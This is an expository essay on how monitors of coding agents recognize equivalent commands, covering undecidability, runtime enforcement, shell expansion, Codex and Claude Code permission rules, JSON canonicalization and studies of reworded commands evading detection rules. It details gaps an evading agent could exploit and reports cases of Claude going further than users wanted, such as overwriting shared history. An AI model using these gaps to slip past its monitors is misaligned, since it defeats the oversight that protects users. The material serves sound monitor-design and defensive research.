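A program can compute canonical forms, which are single representatives of each group of equivalent actions, exactly when the equivalence is decidable. Blass and Gurevich (1984) give a short proof in *Equivalence Relations, Invariants, and Normal Forms*.

If a program can compute the canonical form of any action, it can decide whether actions *a* and *b* are equivalent by computing both forms and checking whether they are identical.

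Now suppose that a program decides equivalence. A second program can then find the canonical form of *a* by testing possible texts, shortest first and alphabetically within each length, until it finds one equivalent to *a*. The search ends at the latest when it reaches *a* itself, since *a* is equivalent to itself. If *b* is equivalent to *a*, the same texts are equivalent to both, so a search for *b* stops at the same text. If *b* is not equivalent to *a*, the two searches stop at different texts, because a text equivalent to both would make them equivalent to each other.

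No algorithm can decide whether any two programs in a general-purpose language behave identically, so none can compute canonical forms for their behavior. Any normalization of such programs therefore errs on some pairs. If it never gives the same form to programs that behave differently, it must give different forms to some that behave identically, and a monitor that relies on it will miss those matches.

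The theorem does not affect Fatmi's email requests, because their equivalence depends only on a few fields that a program can compare. Grochow (2008) gives another easy case, which is checking whether two lists contain the same set of numbers. A program can sort both lists, remove duplicates, and compare the results, which are the lists' canonical forms. The same method would work for two tool calls that name the same recipients in a different order.

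The search in the proof shows that a canonical form exists, but it is too slow to use in practice. The statement `DELETE FROM customers WHERE id = 4711;` has 38 characters, and there are more than 10^75 texts of that length made of printable characters. Blass and Gurevich also show that a fast test for equivalence does not guarantee a fast way to compute a canonical form, where "fast" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the text. They construct an equivalence relation for which no fast algorithm can compute a canonical form, even if the algorithm can find out instantly whether any two texts are equivalent.

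### Decidable does not mean cheap

A Boolean circuit has a fixed number of inputs, each true or false, and combines them with AND, OR and NOT into an output. The conditions in an access rule often have this form, for example "the user is an administrator and the record is not locked". Circuit equivalence is decidable, because a program can try every combination of inputs. But 100 inputs have about 10^30 combinations, and checking a billion per second would take around 40 trillion years.

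Cleverer methods are often far faster, but nobody knows one that is fast in every case. There is good reason to doubt that one exists, because the problem is coNP-complete. A problem is in coNP if every "no" answer has a short proof that a program can check quickly, and it is coNP-complete if it is also at least as hard as every other problem in coNP.

Circuit equivalence is in coNP because a single input on which two circuits differ proves that they are not equivalent. It is also coNP-complete, because any logical formula F can be written as a circuit and compared with a circuit whose output is always false. The two are equivalent exactly when no input makes F true, and determining that is a standard coNP-complete problem. A fast method for comparing circuits would therefore solve every problem in coNP quickly, which would prove that P equals NP.

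### The argument against monitors

The argument from undecidability to the failure of monitors appears in several versions. *The Two Boundaries* (2026) applies Rice's theorem to rules for agents and concludes that no static analysis tool can determine in general whether a program will violate a policy. *Intent-Driven Computing* (2026) makes the same point about rules such as "only accesses approved APIs" and "stays within its refund limit". Applied to equivalence, the argument needs roughly these premises:

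- The agent writes its actions in a general-purpose programming language.
- The monitor has to compare what two actions would do from every starting state.
- It has to handle every pair of actions that the language allows.
- It always has to answer "same" or "different", and never wrongly.
- It has to answer from the text alone, before anything runs.
- No algorithm can do all of this.

It follows that a monitor with this task must fail on some pairs. Monitors may still be able to recognize equivalent actions, since a monitor can be useful without meeting all these requirements. In *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, Evans (2017) similarly concludes from the results about viruses that people have to redefine the problem and aim for solutions that work well in practice.

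The theorem assumes that the agent acts through **a general-purpose language**. This is true of an agent with a shell or a Python interpreter, but not of one that can only call a few API functions with fixed fields. *The Two Boundaries* itself limits the theorem to languages that can express any computation. Developers can therefore avoid the problem by giving the agent a weaker language, but the agent can then do less. Cohen's example is a system that can only display files. No virus can spread in it, and it might suit a fixed database or mail system, but nobody could develop software with it. The restriction also has to go further than removing endless loops, as P and Q show. Some classes of SQL query are restricted enough that their equivalence is decidable.

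Real computers have finite memory, so in principle any real program can be analyzed. It either stops or returns to an earlier state and repeats itself, and a monitor could wait to see which. But a single kilobyte of memory has 2^8192 possible states, so the wait could be impractically long. Pérez-Acle proves that a limit on running time also makes every rule decidable, but that for some programs any checker that is always correct has to run for almost the whole limit, so checking a program can take about as long as running it.

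**Every starting state.** A monitor deciding whether to allow one action only has to check what the action does from the current state. For P and Q with *n* = 5,000, it can run both and compare the results. In general it also needs a time limit, because it is still undecidable whether a program started from the current state will ever delete a file. The monitor needs somewhere to test the action, and a copy of the system can't include another company's billing service. The result is valid only while the state stays the same, as the two `git clean` commands showed.

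Undecidability rules out a method that works for every pair of programs, but Rice himself noted that "there will exist special methods for particular functions." The hard cases may also be rare. Pérez-Acle ran simulations on 2.2 million random programs and on programs built to contradict their own checker, and concluded that the obstacle is "adversarial rather than typical". Random programs are a poor model of an agent's commands, so the simulations don't show how often a monitor would meet a hard case in practice. They do suggest that an agent is unlikely to produce one by accident.

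An agent that is trying to get past the monitor can look for the cases that the monitor handles badly. These need not be long or exotic programs. Pérez-Acle proves that any correct list of rules for recognizing safe programs misses a safe program about as long as the list itself. A monitor that covers only the common cases therefore works well with cooperative agents but offers no guarantee against hostile ones.

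Undecidability rules out a monitor that always answers and never errs, but a monitor can still answer "cannot tell" when it can't resolve a comparison. Some products already refuse commands that are too complex for them to analyze. Since a prohibition should match broadly and an approval narrowly, a monitor should treat an unresolved comparison as a match for a prohibition but not for a saved approval. Both choices are safe, but the first can block work unnecessarily and the second can lead to repeated questions to the user.

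Hamlen and colleagues call this a conservative approximation. For example, no analysis can enforce exactly the rule that a program must eventually stop, but an analysis can accept only programs that stop within 100 steps. Every accepted program obeys the rule, but the analysis also wrongly rejects every program that stops after more than 100 steps. Cohen warned that such caution can build up. In a system that tracks how information spreads between users, each overcautious mark passes to other files, and the system becomes steadily less usable for sharing. Refusing a single command does not affect other files like this, so the warning applies more to monitors that mark data as tainted than to those that judge one call at a time.

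*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that no algorithm can block all dangerous programs without also blocking some harmless ones, and that no finite blacklist can block every dangerous program. Neither result rules out a short allowlist of programs that somebody has proved safe. Such a list blocks every dangerous program, but also many harmless ones. Pérez-Acle therefore replaces perfect classification with a more modest goal, a checkable list that contains every program the gatekeeper must admit and none that it must refuse. Programs in between may be on the list or off it. How well this works in practice depends on how much the gatekeeper must admit.

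Monitors can also be allowed both to miss some violations and to wrongly block some actions, which is normal when the monitor is a language model that scores each action. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) applies a standard result from statistics to this case. For any rate of missed violations, there is a lowest rate of wrongly blocked actions that any rule or combination of judges can achieve with the same information. Doing better requires more information, which the monitor might get by looking up what a variable contains. This result covers a single decision. Once a block changes what the agent tries next, error rates measured on old logs may no longer apply.

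The theorem still applies when a language model replaces a rule-based monitor. A language model chooses its words partly at random, but *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) cites a known result that randomized algorithms with a fixed bound on their chance of error can decide only what ordinary algorithms can decide. A better model may still be right more often on the actions that agents actually produce, which is what matters for most purposes.

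### Analysis, watching and rewriting

The remaining premise was that the monitor must judge an action from its text before anything runs. The monitor could instead watch the program run and step in when necessary, or change the program before it runs. Hamlen and colleagues worked out which policies each approach can enforce. To enforce a policy, in their sense, is to stop every violation without disturbing programs that comply.

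| Policy | Analysis beforehand | Watching execution | Rewriting the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program stops within 100 steps | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The program never writes to the disk's boot sector | No | Yes | Yes |
| The program behaves as if a secret file did not exist | No | No | Yes |
| There is at least one input for which the program stops | No | No | No |

Analyzing a program before it runs can enforce exactly the decidable policies. It finds violations before they cause harm and doesn't slow the program down.

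A monitor that watches a program run can stop it just before it writes to the boot sector, the part of a disk that starts the computer, without having to predict whether it ever will. The same method works for both rules that *Intent-Driven Computing* presents as undecidable. A monitor can block a call to an unapproved API when the agent makes it, and can keep a running total of refunds and block the one that would exceed the limit. Ray treats a similar cap on payments as a standard example of an enforceable policy. Rice's theorem makes it impossible to certify in advance that an agent's program will obey such rules, but this matters less if a monitor can stop the program when it tries to break them.

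How much runtime monitoring helps depends on where the monitor is. A monitor in the agent software watches the agent one tool call at a time. But if a call contains a whole script, the monitor receives only the script's text and must again analyze a program before it runs. To watch the script as it runs, the monitor needs to be at the level of the interpreter or the operating system, where it can observe each file operation but may no longer be able to determine the operation's purpose.

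*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) showed that a monitor that watches a program run can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that some bad thing never happens. Any violation of such a rule must be visible at a definite point in a single run. In Schneider's example, a program must not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor needs only two states, "has not read a file" and "has read a file", and it stops the program if the program tries to send a message in the second state.

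This rule is easy to enforce once the monitor can recognize reading and sending. Schneider notes that there may be many ways to send a message, some "buried deep within the bowels" of the system, and that the definition of sending must include them all. So a monitor that watches execution doesn't have to predict behavior, but it still has to recognize equivalent actions. It compares individual operations rather than whole programs, which is usually easier because an operation such as opening a file has far fewer possible forms than a program.

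Some important rules are not safety properties. "Every customer eventually gets an answer" is not one, because the answer might still come no matter how long a customer has waited. Adding a deadline makes it a safety property, but Schneider notes that a monitor can't enforce a deadline in seconds by stopping the program, since the clock keeps running. Confidentiality in the strict sense is not a safety property either. Whether a program's output reveals a secret depends on what the output would have been if the secret had been different, which a single run doesn't show. A monitor can instead enforce a stricter rule, such as the ban on sending anything after reading a file, but this also blocks many harmless messages.

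Detecting a violation is of little use if the monitor can't prevent it. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, therefore separates the actions that a monitor can control from those that it can only observe. A web search on the model provider's own servers is an action of the second kind. Hamlen and colleagues describe a case in which the monitor detects a violation too late. A program declares that it has finished with a resource, a service gives the resource to another program, and the first program then uses it again. The monitor can detect the second use, but by then both programs have the resource. To prevent this, the monitor would have had to predict, at the time of the declaration, whether the first program would ever use the resource again, which is the halting problem again.

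Irreversible actions narrow the possibilities further. Ray considers the rule that every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation. A gate that must allow or block each call immediately can't enforce this rule, because it can't take back a payment it allowed, and blocking the payment may disturb an agent that was about to confirm. A mechanism that could hold payments until the confirmation arrives could enforce it. Ray's guarantees for exact rules also don't hold for rules that depend on a judgment no program makes reliably, such as whether an email contains personal data. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) rates runtime monitoring as the best available combination of practicality and demonstrated safety, but finds that current systems give guarantees for only one or a few steps ahead.

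Rewriting changes a program before it runs. The new version must obey the policy, and it must be equivalent to the original if the original already obeyed. In the secret file example, untrusted programs may list the directory that contains the file but must behave as if the file were not there. Deciding whether a program complies is as hard as deciding whether two programs are equivalent, so neither analyzing a program nor watching it run can enforce the rule. A rewriter can enforce it by changing every request for a directory listing so that the result omits the file. This prevents programs from reacting to the file without changing how programs that ignored it behave. Giving an agent a database view that omits confidential customers works similarly.

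The rewriter does not determine whether the original program broke the rule. Hamlen and colleagues prove that, for rules about individual runs, rewriting has no advantage over analysis if equivalence between the original and rewritten programs is decidable. In that case, an analyzer could rewrite the program, check whether the result is still equivalent, and so decide whether the original complied. Rewriting is useful because it can preserve an equivalence that no algorithm can decide.

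Rewriting has its own drawbacks. Schneider points out that people have to trust the tools that modify the program. An agent that receives a shortened directory listing may also wrongly conclude, for example, that a file name is free to use. Someone still has to find every operation that could reveal the secret file, because if the rewriter changes directory listings but overlooks a search command, the agent can still find the file.

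## Normalizing the text of commands and API calls

A monitor that cannot determine whether two commands behave identically can still normalize their text and compare the results. Normalizing an action means rewriting it into a more uniform form, for example by removing extra spaces or replacing an alias with the command's full name, though equivalent actions may still end up with different text. The permission rules in Codex and Claude Code work largely on text, which takes little compute to compare and is available before anything runs. But a shell changes a command's text a good deal before it starts a program, so the text a monitor checks may differ from what the computer runs.

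### How a shell turns text into arguments

Most programming languages evaluate an expression by evaluating its parts. A shell mostly works on strings instead. It takes the words of a command, replaces certain codes in them with other text, and passes the resulting list of arguments to a program. Greenberg and Blatt (2019), in *Executable formal semantics for the POSIX shell*, wrote this process down as exact mathematical rules and built a working shell, Smoosh, from them. POSIX is the standard that common shells such as `bash` and `dash` more or less follow, and it divides expansion into four stages:

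1. The shell replaces `~` with a home directory, variables with their values, nested commands with their output, and arithmetic with its result.
2. It splits the results into separate arguments, normally wherever there is a space, unless quotation marks prevent this.
3. It replaces patterns such as `*.txt` with the names of matching files.
4. It removes the quotation marks.

The command `wc -l $(cat list.txt)` counts the lines in the files listed in `list.txt`. The shell first runs `cat list.txt` and replaces the nested command with its output, which in this example is `notes.txt todo.txt`. It then splits that output into two arguments and starts `wc` with `-l`, `notes.txt` and `todo.txt`. A monitor that reads the raw text finds only one file name, `list.txt`, and `wc` never opens that file.

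Small changes to the command alter the result. With quotation marks around the nested command, the shell would not split the output, and `wc` would look for a single file called `notes.txt todo.txt`. If `list.txt` contained `*.txt`, the third stage would turn it into the names of all the text files in the directory. Tildes work differently, because the shell expands them before it substitutes variables. In an example from Greenberg and Blatt, the variable `usr` holds `root`. `echo ~root` prints the home directory of the user `root`, but `echo ~$usr` prints `~root`. A monitor that substituted the variable and then started again from the beginning would wrongly expand `~$usr` to the home directory.

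A monitor also can't simply expand the command in advance, because expansion can have side effects. To expand a nested command, the shell runs it in a second shell and inserts its output, without the trailing line breaks, into the outer command. The nested command has its own words to expand, which may contain further nested commands, so expansion and execution alternate. Arithmetic expansion can also change variables. If `y` is 42 and `x` is 5, `echo $((y += x))` prints 47 and sets `y` to 47.

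Smoosh has a mode that simulates the system calls and shows each step of the expansion. This avoids the side effects, but the simulation must include everything the command would read. Greenberg and Blatt warn that simulating system calls faithfully can require modeling any amount of the operating system.

Even a fully expanded command may be ambiguous. Its first word could name a function, a command built into the shell, or a separate program, and the shell must determine which. The shell runs each command before it reads the next, so one line of a script can redefine a word that a later line uses. Behavior also varies between shells. The relevant parts of the standard describe behavior as "unspecified" 70 times and "undefined" 17 times, and Greenberg and Blatt found bugs in four shells in active use. A monitor that follows the standard perfectly could therefore still be wrong about what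 the shell on a particular machine will do.

People make these mistakes too. Greenberg and Blatt cite a script for the games platform Steam that wiped hard drives because of a misunderstanding about expansion.

### How Codex matches commands

As of May 2026, OpenAI's *Rules* describes an experimental feature that controls which commands Codex can run outside its sandbox. Each rule pairs a pattern with a decision to allow the command, ask the user, or forbid it. If several rules match, the most restrictive decision applies.

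Codex compares lists of arguments rather than raw text, so an extra space between two words makes no difference. Argument order does matter, because the pattern must match the start of the list exactly. A rule for `gh pr view`, which displays a proposed code change on GitHub, matches `gh pr view 7888` but not `gh pr --repo openai/codex view 7888`. Rule authors can add examples that should and should not match, and Codex checks them when it loads the rule.

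Agents often pass a whole script to the shell as one string. Codex splits such a script only if it is a plain chain of commands, each made of ordinary words and joined by `&&`, `||`, `;` or `|`. It then applies the rules to each command separately, so in `git add . && npm test`, a rule that allows `git add` does not also allow `npm test`.

If the script contains a variable, a file pattern, a nested command, a redirection or a loop, Codex treats it as a single call to the shell, with the full text as one argument, instead of splitting it. Most of these features trigger expansion, so this way Codex doesn't have to predict what the shell will do with them.

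OpenAI calls this behavior conservative, and it is for rules that allow commands. A rule that allows `git add` doesn't match a script that Codex hasn't split, so the script gets no exemption from the sandbox. But a rule that forbids a command doesn't match inside such a script either. That missed match is more serious, because only Codex's other controls can then stop the command.

### How Claude Code matches commands

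As of late October 2026, Claude Code compares the text of a command with patterns in which `*` stands for any text. It splits a command at the operators that join its parts, and when it checks prohibitions, it also finds nested commands and commands inside loops. Before matching, it removes certain wrappers (commands that run another command), so a rule for `npm test` also covers `timeout 30 npm test`, which runs the same tests with a time limit.

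The list of wrappers is fixed and leaves out tools such as `docker exec`, which run a command inside a separate environment. For these tools, Anthropic advises users to write rules that name both the tool and the inner command. A rule that allowed the tool with anything after it would allow every command the tool can run.

Claude Code often matches more broadly for prohibitions than for permissions, as the different costs of the two errors would suggest.

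| What Claude Code compares | A permission applies if | A prohibition applies if |
|---|---|---|
| A command with several parts | Every part has permission or only reads | Any part matches |
| A command that starts by setting a variable | The variable is on a list of safe ones and the rest matches | The rest matches, whatever the variable |
| A path through a symbolic link, a file that points to another file | Both the link and its target match | Either one matches |
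| A file in a folder called `src`, for the pattern `src/**` | The folder is directly inside the current directory | The folder is anywhere below the current directory |

The details change quickly. In May 2026, Anthropic's *Configure permissions* listed `git * main` among sample commands to allow. By October, Claude Code showed a startup warning about such a rule, because the asterisk also covers an option that makes Git run another program. Anthropic had also added wrappers to the list by then. Its October documentation states that a rule for shell commands "isn't a security boundary around the program", because it doesn't match the same program started in a different form.

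When Claude Code can't fully parse a command, it asks the user instead of treating the command as read-only. It always asks about commands longer than 10,000 characters. It runs `ls *.txt` without asking because `ls` can only read, but it asks about `sort *.txt`. The shell replaces `*.txt` with matching file names, and `sort` could interpret one of them as its option to write to a file.

GitHub's *Bash Command Parser Specification*, a draft from July 2026, describes a parser for the Copilot agent toolkit that splits a command into parts and extracts the program name from each. The draft states that this is not a full shell parser. If the parser finds no program name, the system denies the command instead of asking for approval, unless a rule contains the command's exact text. GitHub warns developers that a successful result doesn't prove a command is safe, because the parser doesn't check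 what the programs do.

### Fields in an API call

API calls are easier to normalize than shell commands because their fields have names and no shell expands them. But the same JSON data can still be written in many ways. Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, in *RFC 8785*, define the JSON Canonicalization Scheme, which produces a single text for each piece of data so that programs can sign it or compute a hash. A program that follows the scheme does four things:

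1. It removes the spaces and line breaks between elements.
2. It writes numbers and characters in a fixed way, so that `4.50` becomes `4.5`, `2e-3` becomes `0.002`, and the code `\u20ac` becomes `€`.
3. It sorts the fields by name, including the fields of any object inside another.
4. It encodes the result as UTF-8, the most common way of storing text as bytes.

JSON canonicalization turns `{"refund": 4.50, "customer": 4711}` into `{"customer":4711,"refund":4.5}`. The result is a true canonical form, but a match shows only that two texts contain the same JSON data. The tool that receives the call may use a different standard of equivalence.

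The scheme sorts fields but never changes the order of a list. This is right for a list of steps that a tool should carry out in order, but it leads to missed matches for a list of email recipients, where the order normally doesn't matter.

**Default values.** Suppose a payment tool assumes euros when a request doesn't specify a currency. The requests `{"amount":50}` and `{"amount":50,"currency":"EUR"}` then have the same effect but different canonical forms. JSON itself has no default values, which is one reason Rundgren and colleagues expect their scheme to avoid the problems programmers had with an older one for XML, another data format. The tool sets the defaults, so a monitor would have to look them up in the tool's documentation and keep them current. Claude Code doesn't fill them in, so a rule that names a value for a parameter doesn't match when the agent omits that parameter, even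 if the tool then uses that value.

The scheme relies on a 64-bit number format that can't represent every whole number above about nine quadrillion. A program that reads 9007199254740993 into this format gets 9007199254740992. If a company used customer numbers that long, requests to delete two different customers could have the same canonical form, so approving one would also approve the other. Rundgren and colleagues recommend sending such numbers as text, in quotation marks. The scheme formally excludes numbers that don't fit the format, but a parser may round them before anyone checks.

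**Characters.** Unicode, the standard catalog of characters, can represent "é" as one character or as an "e" followed by an accent. The two look identical on the screen, but the scheme treats them as different and requires programs to leave text as it is. That is sensible for a signature, which should become invalid if anything changes, but a monitor would need to account for whether the tool treats the two spellings as the same name.

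**Repeated fields.** The scheme does not allow an object to contain the same field name twice. Otherwise, the monitor might use the first value and the tool the second, and the monitor would approve a different request from the one the tool carries out.

The scheme would merge the two of Fatmi's three email requests that differ only in the order of their fields. The third has a stray space and an empty field, so it would keep a separate form.

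File paths need separate treatment because JSON stores them as ordinary text. The scheme leaves `docs/notes.txt` and `docs/./notes.txt` unchanged, although both lead to the same file. Normalizing a path requires knowing that the field contains one and which system will interpret it. Claude Code rewrites the Windows path `C:\Users\alice` as `/c/Users/alice` before it compares paths, and for web requests it ignores capitalization and a final dot in the host name. These changes require only the text, but following a symbolic link requires looking at the disk, where the link may later change. Claude Code's file tools therefore check again, when they open the file, that the path still leads to the location the permission check approved.

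### When rewriting gives a unique form

Normalization often applies a set of rules that each replace one piece of text with another. These rules give every text a unique final form if they have two properties, termination and confluence. Termination means that the rewriting always stops. Confluence means that if different steps lead from one text to two different results, further steps can bring both results to a common text, so the order of the steps doesn't matter.

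Termination and confluence together ensure that every text has exactly one final form, meaning one that no rule can change. Termination guarantees that the text reaches a final form. If it had two, confluence would let the rules turn both into the same text. But no rule can change either one, so they must already be identical.

Rules that only remove text, such as extra spaces or wrappers, always finish because each step makes the text shorter. Rules that expand aliases may run forever. For example, many people define `ls` as an alias for `ls --color`, which adds colors to a list of files. A rule that expands every alias it finds would turn `ls` into `ls --color`, then `ls --color --color`, and so on. Shells prevent this by not expanding an alias again inside its own replacement.

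Confluence can fail when two sensible rules interact. In a path, `..` means the directory above, so one rule might delete a directory's name together with the `..` after it. Another rule might replace a symbolic link with its target. Suppose `/home/ana/current` is a link to `/srv/releases/7`, and an agent asks for `/home/ana/current/../notes.txt`. Deleting `current/..` first gives `/home/ana/notes.txt`. Replacing the link first gives `/srv/releases/7/../notes.txt` and then `/srv/releases/notes.txt`. Linux follows the link first, so a monitor that deleted `current/..` first would check the wrong file.

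If the rules are known to stop, the designer can check confluence by looking at single steps instead of comparing every possible sequence of steps. By Newman's lemma, it is enough to show that whenever two rules apply to the same text, their results can reach a common text.

Even with unique forms, two texts count as the same only if the rules connect them. The commands `sort names.txt | uniq` and `sort -u names.txt` both print a sorted list of names without repeats, but no rule about spaces, quotation marks, aliases or wrappers connects them, so they keep different forms. A designer could add a rule for this pair, but other pairs would remain, and undecidability means that no set of rules with both properties can capture identical behavior for all programs. The SQL statement and the API request that delete customer 4711 are even harder to connect because they don't share a language.

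This matters most for prohibitions. *One Goal, Many Commands* (Chen and Lin, 2026), a study from Ohio State University, examined 1,709 denylists for coding agents. Depending on the file operation, 69.0% to 98.6% of the lists that blocked it still left another way to perform it.

### Other controls and the cost of asking

The companies that make these agents reply that command rules are only one of several controls. OpenAI (2026) describes how its own staff use Codex with rules, a sandbox, approvals, limits on network access, and logs of the agent's actions. Anthropic likewise recommends combining permission rules with a sandbox, which doesn't depend on how a command is worded. It says that a rule prohibiting a command covers the form Claude usually produces.

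This answer is reasonable for a denylist with gaps, but less convincing for a rule that allows too much. A denylist with gaps still stops an agent that uses the ordinary command by mistake, and if the agent uses another command, the sandbox may still prevent the damage. But in Codex, a rule that allows a command lets it run outside the sandbox, so the sandbox can't make up for a rule that matches too broadly.

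Human approval is also a weaker control than it seems. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so this figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless. Anthropic also had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

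The testers worked in a test environment where none of their own files were at risk, so they may have been less careful than usual. Those who got through more than 50 requests may also have been hastier than the rest, which would exaggerate the decline. And Anthropic sells the automatic alternative it compared them with. Still, the share would have to be several times higher before a person could count as a reliable check.

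Asking the user whenever the parser is unsure therefore reduces safety as well as taking time. Suppose a parser fails on 100 commands, one of them dangerous. If people catch 13.6% of dangerous commands, asking about all 100 means 99 unnecessary questions and an 86% chance that the dangerous command runs anyway. Users also find ways to avoid the questions. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active command-line users had written their own rule allowing some shell commands by June 2026. It reports that 5% allowed every command and another 43% had rules for interpreters such as Python, which allow nearly as much because an interpreter can run almost anything.

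Refusing the command may often be better than asking a person to approve it, because the agent doesn't get tired and could send the same work again as a few plain commands that the parser can handle. But an agent that keeps rewording a refused command may happen on a version that the monitor fails to recognize. A limit on retries reduces this risk. In Claude Code's auto mode, manual approval returns after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session.

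In auto mode, a language model called the classifier judges each action and answers most of the questions that would otherwise go to the user. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the experiment, and Anthropic made it the default for most individual and team subscribers in August 2026. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier is instructed to judge what an action would do rather than how the command looks, so it doesn't depend on one normalized text. For example, if an agent writes a script to a file and then runs it, the classifier considers the contents of the script. Since then, Anthropic has also given it some information about the current state, such as whether a Git repository contains unsaved work that a command might discard.

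An early version of the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic's employees. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted, though the true rate is quite uncertain because the sample is small. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. In one, a user had asked Claude to clean up a proposed code change, and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the history of the shared code. The classifier was better at identifying what a command would do than at deciding whether it was the same action the user had approved.

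## Evidence from malware detection on disguised commands

Companies that defend their networks have long had to recognize known commands when they are worded differently, and security researchers have measured how well this works. Company computers record events, such as a program starting and the command line that started it. A SIEM (security information and event management) system collects these records and scans them with detection rules written by experts. A rule is much like an entry in an agent's denylist, except that a match alerts a human analyst instead of blocking the command. The possible errors are missed matches, where an attack raises no alert, and false matches, where a harmless event raises one.

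### Rules that miss reworded commands

Sigma is a large public collection of detection rules in a common format. In *You Cannot Escape Me*, Uetz, Herzog and colleagues (2024) examined the 292 Sigma rules that, as of February 2021, covered program starts on Windows. For each rule, they tried to run a command that the rule was meant to catch and checked that it matched. They then looked for another command line that performed exactly the same action without matching that rule or any rule that the original command had not triggered.

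Uetz and colleagues found such variants for 129 rules, or 44%. Of these, 110 rules failed completely, and 19 failed partially, because they listed several alternatives and the variants avoided only some. For another 51 rules, a variant seemed possible, but they could not confirm one. Twelve more rules were faulty and did not detect even what they were meant to detect.

The variants changed the command line in five ways:

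- **Insertion** adds characters that the program ignores.
- **Substitution** replaces a character or an argument with a synonym.
- **Omission** leaves out characters that the program doesn't need.
- **Reordering** changes the order of the arguments.
- **Recoding** writes an argument in a different notation.

These are ordinary features of command lines. For example, omitting `-n 10` from `head -n 10 notes.txt` doesn't change the output. People can therefore avoid a rule by accident, and Uetz and colleagues count accidental variants together with deliberate ones. They consider it practically impossible to fix the rules by hand, because no rule writer can anticipate every variation. The 44% is probably a low estimate for these rules, because Uetz and colleagues used only simple changes and excluded the 51 uncertain cases. It may not hold for other kinds of rule, which they did not study systematically.

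### How AMIDES finds the variants

Uetz and colleagues then built AMIDES, a program that looks for commands that resemble a rule without matching it. It processes each event in five steps:

1. It takes the command line and deletes certain characters that someone could insert almost anywhere without changing what the command does.
2. It splits the rest into words at spaces and punctuation marks. It drops numbers of more than three digits and strings of more than 30 characters, which are mostly timestamps and identifiers.
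3. It turns the words into a list of numbers, giving rare words more weight than common ones.
4. A classifier scores the list. Its training data consisted of search terms from the Sigma rules, as examples of malicious commands, and ordinary events from the company's own network. If the score exceeds a threshold, AMIDES raises an alert.
5. For each alert, a further set of classifiers, one for each rule, ranks the rules that the command probably avoided. The analyst receives the top ten.

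The original rules keep running alongside AMIDES, so it can only add detections. Training on rules also saves a company the work of recording attacks. Uetz and colleagues trained a second version on 461 recorded commands that matched the rules, and it performed about as well as the version trained on the rules themselves.

The researchers collected four weeks of events from a company network with more than 50,000 users. They trained AMIDES on the first two weeks and tested it on the other two, along with 512 variants they had written themselves. At its default setting, AMIDES detected 358 of the variants (70%) and raised no false alerts on more than 74 million ordinary events. For the detected variants, it ranked the rule that the variant had avoided first in 63% of cases and among the top ten in 95%.

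The detection rate may be somewhat inflated, because the same researchers wrote the variants and designed the first step, which deletes characters that many of the variants contained. The absence of false alerts may be partly due to the lack of variety in the data. The events came from machines that ran a remote-controlled browser and a few related applications, and only 266 different program names appeared in four weeks. Activity on a software developer's computer would be much more varied.

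The first three steps are a coarse form of normalization. Because AMIDES ignores word order, `cp draft.txt final.txt` and `cp final.txt draft.txt` produce the same list of numbers, although the first overwrites the final version and the second overwrites the draft. AMIDES also drops four-digit numbers, so a command to delete customer 4711 produces the same list as one to delete customer 4712. This does little harm in a system that alerts an analyst to anything resembling an attack, but a monitor that reused approvals on the same basis would let an agent with approval to delete customer 4711 delete customer 4712 instead.

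### Why rare events make false alerts decisive

The base rate is the share of all events that are actually malicious. Let *r* be the base rate, *d* the share of malicious events that a detector catches, and *f* the share of harmless events that it wrongly flags. The share of alerts that are correct is then

`r × d / (r × d + (1 − r) × f)`

The AMIDES test had about 145,000 ordinary events for every variant. A detector that caught 70% of the variants and wrongly flagged 0.1% of ordinary events would have raised about 74,000 false alerts in two weeks, and only about one alert in 200 would have been correct. Analysts who received that many alerts would soon stop reading them carefully.

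AMIDES itself has this problem if its threshold is lowered slightly. It could then detect 75% of the variants, but only about one alert in ten would be correct, with roughly 3,500 false alerts for 26 more detections. One cause is an ordinary Windows program whose roughly 188,000 launches scored close to the threshold because its name appears in several rules. A list of known harmless commands would fix that case.

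Google handles even larger volumes by filtering in stages, as Momeni, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Democratizing ML for Enterprise Security*. Its computers record up to 250 billion events a day. For one common type of attack, deliberately loose rules reduce these to about 70,000, a small classifier reduces those to about five, and removing duplicates leaves roughly one case for an analyst every two days. Google sets the classifier's threshold partly by how many cases its analysts can handle, so the low number of cases isn't evidence that few attacks get through.

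The analysts' decisions also help train the classifier. On a year of Google's command lines, a version without retraining found 43 real attacks and raised 107 false alerts. A version that Google retrained daily on the analysts' decisions found the same 43 attacks and ten more, with 30 false alerts, though the number of attacks that both versions missed is unknown.

### Models that detect disguise

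A command's wording can reveal that somebody has disguised it even if its purpose remains unclear. In *Command-line Obfuscation Detection using Small Language Models*, Outrata, Polak and Kopp (2024) trained a small model at Cisco to recognize disguised commands. The model first learned what ordinary command lines look like from about 40 million records, by finding words that another model had replaced, a task similar to spotting a disguise. They then trained it on 540,000 ordinary commands, 52,500 that obfuscation tools had generated, and 1,500 real disguised commands.

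On the test set, 99.97% of the model's alerts were correct, and it wrongly flagged about one ordinary command in 26,000. Outrata and colleagues then ran it on three days of new records, about 24 million commands, and checked the alerts by hand.

| What the model flagged | First version, three days | After retraining, four days |
|---|---|---|
| Disguised and malicious | 38 | 64 |
| Disguised but harmless | 148 | 6 |
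| Not disguised | 583 | 21 |
| Share of alerts that were disguised and malicious | 5% | 70% |

The test set contained one disguised command for every ten ordinary ones, whereas Outrata and colleagues estimate the real ratio at about one in 300,000. The drop from 99.97% to 5% therefore doesn't mean the model became worse at its task. The two percentages also measure slightly different things, because the second counts harmless disguised commands as errors.

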